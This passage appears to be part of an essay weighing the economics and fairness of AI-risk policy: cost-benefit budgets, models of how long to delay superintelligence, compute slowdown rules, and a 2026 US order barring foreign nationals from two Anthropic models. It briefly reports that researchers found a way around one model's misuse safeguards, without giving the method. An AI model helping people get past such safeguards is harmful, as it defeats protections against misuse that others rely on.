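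Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their main estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. After allowing for survivors and for people who die of other causes first, they estimate that the average American has a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

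Their proposed measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. About $176 billion would continue the pandemic plans in President Biden's 2023 budget, and $122 billion would pay for a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised cost, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk.

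This split makes the proposal easier to defend to people who doubt forecasts about AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Past events can therefore justify most of the budget, but not the AI spending. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

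### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, for instance when they buy bike helmets or turn down better-paid but more dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

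Shulman and Thornley assume that their package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which on their assumptions would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because agencies treat later benefits as worth less, and get $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

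They have no data behind the figure of 0.1 points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That may well be right, but on their cautious assumptions the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

A simpler sum shows how much depends on the value of a life. Suppose a country of 340 million people uses $10 million per statistical life, and a measure cuts by 0.1 percentage points a risk that would kill everyone. The measure is worth

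$$0.001 \times 340{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 3.4 \text{ trillion dollars},$$

or $10,000 per head. A country that used $1 million per life would value the same cut at $1,000 per head. Its people would be just as dead in a catastrophe, and they may want to live just as much, but they have less money to spend on safety. Real figures differ too. New Zealand's was 4.7 million New Zealand dollars in 2019, according to Crampton (2019), in *Politics and the price of a life, or a friend*, when the US figure was 10.9 million US dollars.

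### What the method takes for granted

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. If a fund could send protective equipment to only one of the two countries in the example, this method would favour the richer one even if the equipment cost several times as much per person there. The same figures could benefit the poorer country when a risk threatens everyone at once. Preventing extinction protects both countries, and a coalition that shared the cost in proportion to willingness to pay would charge people in the richer country ten times as much as people in the poorer one.

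Within the United States, the Department of Transportation uses one average figure for the value of a life, so a poor person's life counts for as much as a rich person's. For costs, however, Chen (2018) points out in *What's in a Number* that a dollar means more to the poor than to the rich, so an analysis of overall well-being ought to give poor people's dollars more weight.

A measure can also pass the test regardless of who pays for it. Sen, in *Discipline of CBA*, lists "sufficiency of potential compensation" among the method's usual assumptions, meaning it is enough that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the package costs about $1,200 per American and brings benefits worth about $1,960. If what people would pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, then charging everyone the same $1,200 would leave anyone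 earning less than about 62% of the average paying more than the benefits are worth to them. Nobody would be in that position if the government took the same percentage of everyone's income instead. The cost-benefit result is the same in both cases, so the fairness of the budget depends on a tax decision that the analysis doesn't settle.

National borders matter even more, because the main calculation counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the people whom a lower global risk would protect. Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for including foreigners, and note that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. Leaving foreigners out makes their calculation cautious, since including them would only add to the benefits. But an analysis that leaves out benefits abroad will presumably leave out costs abroad too, and could justify a measure that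 made Americans safer but left people in other countries worse off.

Counting lives gives a child and an 80-year-old equal weight. Shulman and Thornley also try counting years of life, which gives the child more weight. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a figure that US health researchers often cite, it would be worth about $206 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure is out of date and never had much justification, though they believe many of the individual measures would pass even at that value.

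Cost-benefit analysis gives people who aren't born yet no weight of their own. The usual value of a life also doesn't include much of what is special about extinction, because it is based on the choices of workers who accept dangerous jobs and expect their children and towns to outlive them. A worker who cares about that might pay more to prevent extinction than to prevent her own death in an accident.

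Most of these are questions of fair distribution. Two people with the same religion and ambitions can disagree about whether the rich should pay more, or whether an American official should count deaths in India. How much age should matter is partly a question about the good, since someone who thinks a life can be complete at 80 may see less loss in a death at that age. How much weight to give unborn people is harder to classify, because it depends on whether a person who never exists can lose anything and on whether it is good in itself for humanity to continue.

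Cost-benefit analysis raises the question of neutrality most directly by using people's preferences to measure benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as an Expression of Liberal Neutrality* presents the method, as governments apply it, as the state's attempt to avoid taking sides between conceptions of the good. On this view, an official who values a helmet at what people pay for it doesn't have to ask why they want to stay alive.

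Chen doubts that this works. People make mistakes about what is good for them. Correcting these mistakes requires a view of what is good for people, but if they go uncorrected, satisfying someone's preference may not benefit that person. The choice of measure also affects policy. Using reported life satisfaction, for example, would probably lead governments to put more effort into reducing unemployment. Chen doesn't claim to have proved that the method can't be made neutral.

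Cost-benefit analysis is easier to defend than usual when the benefit is survival, because few people's wish to live rests on a mistake. People disagree more about how much of everything else to give up for a little more safety. A government can't give each citizen a different risk of extinction, so it has to choose one level for everyone, whether or not they expect eternal life. Averaging what citizens would pay is a fairly even-handed way to choose, though it gives richer people more influence. It doesn't resolve objections of principle. If a citizen thinks the state has no right to monitor her, the analysis can count her objection only as the sum she would pay to avoid being monitored.

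### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package is worth its price. Jones (2025) considers a society's total spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones, an economist at Stanford, was struck that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In the model, one average person stands in for the whole population and divides her income between consumption and safety. After ten years the risk comes due once, and everyone either dies or lives on. AI arrives whatever she does; whether to launch it at all is a separate question. The baseline assumptions are:

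- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- no amount of money can remove more than half of it;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
- future generations count for nothing.

She should keep spending until the consumption she gives up matters to her as much as the extra safety. If $s$ is the share of income she spends on safety, this gives

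$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v,$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $v$ is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%. Solving the full model with the baseline assumptions gives a much larger answer, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

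| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages aren't the odds that spending is worthwhile, because they depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk.

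Jones's result complicates Shulman and Thornley's argument. Their package costs $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of US GDP, while Jones's baseline is about $13,000 per person per year. Jones gives no weight to future people, so leaving them out doesn't guarantee a budget that voters would tolerate. Shulman and Thornley say that policies based on cost-benefit analysis tend not to require much more of citizens than is in their own interests. In Jones's model the spending is in the average person's interest, but she might still vote against it, either because she doubts the forecast or because she wouldn't pay that much for a slightly better chance of survival.

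A model with one average person also has no rich or poor and no old or young, so it can't show who should pay. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the money on safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies a related choice inside a single AI company, which can take computing power for safety work either from its customers or from research on more capable models. Customers would lose services now in the first case and wait longer for better ones in the second. Using one leading company's 2026 accounts, Gan calculates that customers would lose less for the same reduction in risk if the computing power came from research.

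### Is a standard method a neutral one?

Shulman and Thornley point out that they aren't asking governments to make decisions in a radically new way. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to costs and benefits. Sunstein (2021), in *Some Benefits and Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, says the American administrative state has become a "cost-benefit state".

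This is a good argument for consistency. A government that spends millions to prevent one expected death on the roads owes its citizens an explanation if it won't spend the same to prevent one in a pandemic. But people who thought cost-benefit analysis was unfair to the poor when agencies applied it to roads will have the same complaint about catastrophes. Treating current practice as the neutral starting point repeats the mistake in Patten's tax example, where renewing two unequal rates looks neutral only because they are already law.

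Current practice also changes with the government. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. According to the Sabin Center's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version lowered the discount rate to 2%, advised agencies on analysing who gains and who loses, and explained when they could count effects abroad. It also expanded the use of income weighting, which McKenney's *Updating Circular A-4* describes as a way to recognise that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. Early in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 version. At a 2% discount rate, Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion would have been about $1.04 trillion.

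In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* quotes Jeffrey Holmstead, who used to run the agency's air office, as saying the law requires it to consider both costs and benefits but not in any particular way. An official who can cite uncertainty to leave out deaths from soot, which researchers have studied for decades, could easily do the same with deaths from AI.

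Lenman argues that cost-benefit findings can sometimes inform political deliberation but can't replace it. Chen suggests that agencies could inform it by preparing a separate analysis for each reasonable theory of the good that people actually hold. They could do the same for the disputes about age, income and borders, so that legislators could see which disputes change the result. For Shulman and Thornley's package, the forecast may matter more than the values. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, as they think likely, it is worth about $1 trillion even when a year of life is valued at $50,000, and it easily passes the cost-benefit test.

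## Delaying advanced AI: who loses by waiting

Shulman and Thornley based their budget on the wish of people alive today to stay alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the same wish but concludes that it can be a reason to hurry, which many supporters of survival-first policies would dislike. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people it could have saved would die during every year of delay.

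This is awkward for proposals such as the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a prohibition with no fixed end, or the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Opponents of rapid development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery but will die fairly soon without it, and has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

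### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. In the simplest version of his model, the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live, which works out at about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch carries a risk $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

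$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom warns against reading 97% as an acceptable risk, since this version leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives.

It also leaves out the option of launching later, when safety research has made the launch less dangerous. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, $m_1$ the rate after it, $p_0$ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and $g$ the fraction by which safety research cuts that risk each year. With $r = -\ln(1-g)$, the delay that gives the longest average life is

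$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right).$$

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom's results include the following.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
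| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is large and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if research reduces the risk faster. If research makes almost no progress, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

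These are averages over everyone alive, but the same formula gives very different results depending on how many years a person has left. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years for the average person, almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left, and about four months for someone with 10 years left.

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, today's 20% risk falls by 5% a year until then, and the best pause after it arrives lasts about nine months. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

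### A year's delay at 20 and at 80

A simpler calculation shows why age matters so much. Suppose a safe arrival gives everyone alive a very long life, and ignore the value of the year spent waiting. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe now, $m$ a person's chance of dying from other causes in the next year, and $d$ the amount by which a year's delay would cut the risk. With a launch today, the person's chance of getting the long life is $1-p$. With a launch next year, they have to survive the year first, so the chance is $(1-m)(1-p+d)$. Waiting helps them only if

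$$d > \frac{m(1-p)}{1-m}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying in the next year benefits from a one-year delay only if it cuts the risk by more than about 5.7 percentage points. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying needs a cut of only 0.09 points. If a year of safety research lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay raises the 20-year-old's chance of a very long life from 90% to 90.9% but lowers the 80-year-old's from 90% to 85.5%.

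Some people can't gain from waiting. If a person's chance of dying within the year, $m$, is greater than the risk of catastrophe at launch, $p$, even a year's delay that removed the whole risk would leave them worse off. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, this is true of anyone whose illness gives them more than a 10% chance of dying within the year.

These results depend heavily on the first assumption. Suppose a safe arrival would give the 80-year-old 20 more years instead of centuries, and the year spent waiting counts as a year of life. The cut in risk she needs to justify the delay then falls from 5.7 points to about half a point, because a year is now a substantial part of what she could gain. If AI would not lengthen her life at all, she gains from a delay even when safety research achieves nothing, since the delay postpones a danger without taking any extra years from her. The argument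 that delay is unfair to the old is therefore only as strong as the forecast that superintelligence will extend their lives, and soon enough to benefit them.

### How much depends on longer lives

An earlier model by Jones supports this. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) is about when society should keep using AI that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), models an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but poses a single, immediate risk of extinction. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value fairly fast, as economists commonly assume, the limit is 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and could lose everything.

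If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no great medical advances should therefore tolerate a much smaller risk than Bostrom's model suggests.

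Jones's model compares using the AI with never using it, though he acknowledges that waiting until the risk can be lowered may be best. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and in the corrected results some pause is best in certain cases.

### Who bears the cost of a delay

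Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait. People whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. Jones likewise finds that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to the worst-off, and Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for an early launch.

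The argument works better for age and illness than for poverty. A poor person gains from an early launch only if the benefits reach them, and the calculations in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume that everyone gets the longer life. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments to themselves, or that the treatments might spread slowly. If only 1% of people ever got them, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be about 54 years instead of 1,400. The launch would still raise the average at any risk up to 25%, but the other 99% would be running that risk for no extra years. A poor 80-year-old who will never get the treatment has good reason to prefer a delay.

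Delaying advanced AI burdens some people more than others. A delay can be good for a younger sister and fatal for an older one, even if both want the same things from life.

### Which ways of life a delay favours

People of the same age and health can also disagree about a delay because they value different things. Of two healthy 50-year-old women, one might want to live for centuries and see what far greater minds discover. The other might think a good life includes growing old and making way for the young, and hope that her grandchildren will live in a world she would recognise. A delay is much worse for the first woman by her own standards, since she may die before superintelligence arrives, but it gives the second more of what she values. Another LessWrong reader argued that many people, religious or not, might dislike a world transformed by superintelligence almost as much as the end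 of humanity.

A government that delays AI only to reduce the chance that AI kills people satisfies both neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification, because it has not judged whether anyone ought to want a thousand-year life. A government that delayed AI because it considered such a life unnatural would satisfy neither, even if it passed the same law.

Neither delaying nor launching advanced AI is neutral in effect. A delay sets back people who prize life extension, compared with a world where companies develop AI as fast as they can. A launch sets back people who prize continuity, compared with human life as it is now, and later laws are unlikely to restore what they lose. This illustrates why Rawls thought neutrality of effect was unattainable. Neutrality of treatment gives more guidance, because a government can ban dangerous AI projects while leaving people free to pursue longer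 lives by other means, such as drug research.

Some of Bostrom's assumptions are not neutral. In one set of results, he discounts later years of life at 3% a year, and the best delay is 29 years if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. When he then assumes that a year of life after superintelligence is twice as good as a year now, the best delay falls to zero. The first 50-year-old may well agree with that assumption, but the second might think such a year was worth less than one now. A government that used Bostrom's figure to justify an early launch would rely on a contested view of the good.

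Bostrom also considers the view that a human life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so further years add little. This view would make the best delay significantly longer, because the old would have less to gain and an early death for the young would matter more. He thinks the view appeals to people largely because old age now brings frailty and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years. Someone could also believe that a life should end for reasons unrelated to frailty.

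### Can a government count only people now alive?

Several LessWrong readers objected that no government decides this way. One pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste centuries ahead. He was also confident that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, though in Bostrom's model this would be almost no loss. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to their successors. He thinks they act more as if they aim to benefit current citizens than as if they aim to benefit all possible future people equally.

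Both can be right, because it is possible to give future people some weight without counting them equally. Even a modest concern for them changes the results a good deal. On the same LessWrong page, a reader recalculated the case in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay for people now alive is then eight months. If those people would accept a 10% shorter life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

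Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes society less willing to risk extinction if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, it makes society more willing, and risks of around 90% can become worth taking, because every later generation would live longer. But this result assumes that the only options are using the AI now and never using it. If it can be launched later and more safely, future generations can have their longer lives anyway, and someone who cares mainly about them has little reason to hurry.

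Public justification is a separate problem for the surgical comparison. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and argues that a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, an early launch would force most people into a gamble they reject. Bostrom answered a reader's similar complaint by saying that one can work out what a choice would mean for people without saying who should make it. Dying people haven't consented to a delay either, but a delay leaves them with the illness they already had, while a launch exposes healthy people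 to a new danger.

A catastrophe could also be far more uneven than any delay. Even an event that killed everyone at once would take about 60 years of life from a 20-year-old and fewer than 10 from most 80-year-olds. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and says the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This makes a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of humanity equally bad in his model. Jones also treats them as equally bad, but acknowledges that many people think the two are different.

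Extinction prevents all future generations, while a catastrophe with survivors harms some people and spares others. If the victims were mostly people in poor countries, or people with no say in the launch, their complaint would be much stronger than that of someone who lost a year's chance of a longer life because of a delay. The people who felt safest would also have the most reason to launch early. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) finds that taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

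### Slowing down when nobody knows how fast safety improves

Every delay in Bostrom's table depends on the yearly cut in risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies what a regulator can promise without knowing it. He describes four proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models;
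- minimum shares of a company's compute, or computing power, for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1% a month.

A regulator might want to combine a cap on risk with a deadline, so that a rival country doesn't have time to overtake. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the regulator can allow 12 more months, for a total of 30. By the end of development, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's central estimate of how productive this research is, that would take at least 17 months, even with all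 of the company's compute. If the research were only 57% as productive, it would take all 30 months and leave no compute for development. If it were any less productive, no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline.

A company can still do a lot with a short delay, because the supply of compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, it doubles every six months. A company that spends the first year on safety can then follow its original schedule one year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can put the rest into more safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers get no services for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's central estimate, customers lose only 4.1% under another plan that keeps both promises.

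Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Still, they show that the design of a slowdown affects who loses by it. If the customers include hospitals and drug companies, diverting all their compute to safety research would slow medical progress and further burden the sick.

Slowing down can also be dangerous. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a more capable model from the danger of running one, which grows with every month the model is in use. Spreading the same progress over more months leaves the danger of creating models unchanged and adds to the danger of running them, unless researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

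### Making up for a delay

People who lose from a policy are usually compensated with money, but money can't give a dying person what the delay may take from them, while better medicine could. In the earlier example, a year's delay had to cut the risk by 5.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for the 80-year-old. If new treatments halved her chance of dying that year, from 6% to 3%, a cut of 2.8 points would be enough.

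Bostrom agrees that medical progress would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. Waiting 50 years for safety research would then expose them to about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

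Policymakers could therefore exempt specialised medical AI from a pause, reserve compute for it, and fund faster clinical trials. But Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Faster medical progress would probably come too late for many people who are already very ill. It would also do little for someone who values rapid scientific progress for its own sake, just as rebuilding houses elsewhere does little for a sect whose religion depends on living in its valley.

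A government can also reduce the burden by choosing when to pause. If Bostrom is right that safety research is most productive once a launch-ready system exists, a year's pause then gives more protection than a year's pause now, with the same number of deaths from other causes. The main danger of waiting until then is that companies or rival states may refuse to stop so close to launch.

The form of the pause affects who gains power. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But it leaves the decision to a company in which most of the people at risk have no say. Voters could hold a government accountable for a moratorium, but if the moratorium exempted national security, it might move the work into secret military projects and increase the risk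 of a coup. An international ban would need enough surveillance to detect cheating, and might never end.

Bostrom gives an age-related reason for this last worry. If the people who control a pause are never very old or very sick, it will always be in their interest to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them. A fixed end date would partly protect the old and the sick if extending the pause required a new vote and fresh evidence that it was making AI safer.

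## The June 2026 United States order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

A pause keeps advanced AI from everyone for a time, but a government can also restrict access for only some people. In June 2026, the United States Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for two and a half weeks. Anthropic had released both models days earlier.

### Early access, shutdown and return

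Anthropic was already limiting who could use its new model before the government intervened. In April 2026, the company had Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to organisations that could use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

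On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them work in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. So the company looked mainly at how many people depended on an organisation's software.

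Fable 5 became publicly available on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners received it. On 11 June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for every customer. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59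 p.m. Eastern time.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had so far restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing foreign partners with the government.

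In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July.

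### National security as a reason

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly argued that anyone who got around the safeguards would have a working cyber weapon.

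Neither reason mentions extinction, so the order was not a survival-first policy in the strict sense. An attack that affects 100 million people could be a disaster but falls far short of the five billion deaths that Shulman and Thornley require for a global catastrophe. The case is still useful because a government that thought a model might kill everyone could try to issue the same kind of order. It would have less reason to sort people by nationality, however, because an accidental global catastrophe would be equally dangerous whether an American or a foreigner caused it, and would kill that person either way.

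Among Americans, national security is a fairly neutral reason. Religious believers and scientists both want hospitals and power stations to keep working, whatever else they want. The reason also doesn't rest on a low opinion of any foreigner's way of life, so the order seems to satisfy neutrality of justification even toward the people it excluded. But a reason that is neutral between ways of life can still favor one country over others.

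A woman who runs the computer systems of a hospital in Berlin would have good reason to want hostile intelligence services kept away from a powerful hacking tool, since they might use it on her hospital. To that extent, she would share the American government's reason for the order. But the safety of Americans would give her little reason to accept weaker defences for her own patients, and if part of the aim is to keep the United States ahead of other countries, she would have a reason to object.

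Her position differs from that of someone burdened by a measure that prevents extinction. Such a measure protects even the people it burdens most, because nobody can be left out of the benefit. But a government can give cyber defence to some people and withhold it from others. In an invented example, attackers with access to a model would do 50 units of damage in the United States and 50 abroad, while foreign defenders with access would prevent 70 units of damage abroad from other attacks. If a rule shuts out all the attackers and all the foreign defenders, Americans gain 50 units. Foreigners avoid 50 units of damage but suffer the 70 that their defenders would have prevented, so they lose 20. The world as a whole gains 30, but the people the rule excludes would be better off without it.

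A defender of the order might appeal to the more general principle that every state may put the security of its own citizens first. The woman in Berlin could accept this, and she probably expects the German government to act on it. But few states can use the principle in this way. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced models. The principle is therefore much more useful to those two countries, even though it applies to every state.

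A defender of the order could also deny that the United States owed foreign nationals a justification. Public justification applies to coercion, and Lutnick threatened to penalize Anthropic, not its customers. This answer is reasonable for someone in Berlin, who lost a service that a foreign company had no duty to sell her, but poor for a Canadian engineer who lives in California. The engineer obeys American law and pays American taxes, and the order kept her from doing part of her job. Theories that define the public as a state's citizens exclude her, although the state coerces her much as it coerces her neighbours.

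### Three rules with the same justification

The aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile users could support at least three rules. The government could grant access by nationality, as the terms of Lutnick's first letter did. It could grant access only to vetted partners, as the second letter did for Mythos 5. Or it could deny access to everyone, which was the practical effect of the first letter.

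| | By nationality | Vetted partners only | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model for defence | US citizens and permanent residents | Listed organisations and their staff | Nobody |
| Who bears the commercial loss | Foreign customers, US firms with foreign staff, and Anthropic | Customers off the list, and Anthropic | All customers, and Anthropic |
| What officials decide | Which foreigners get a licence | Who joins or leaves the list | When the ban ends |

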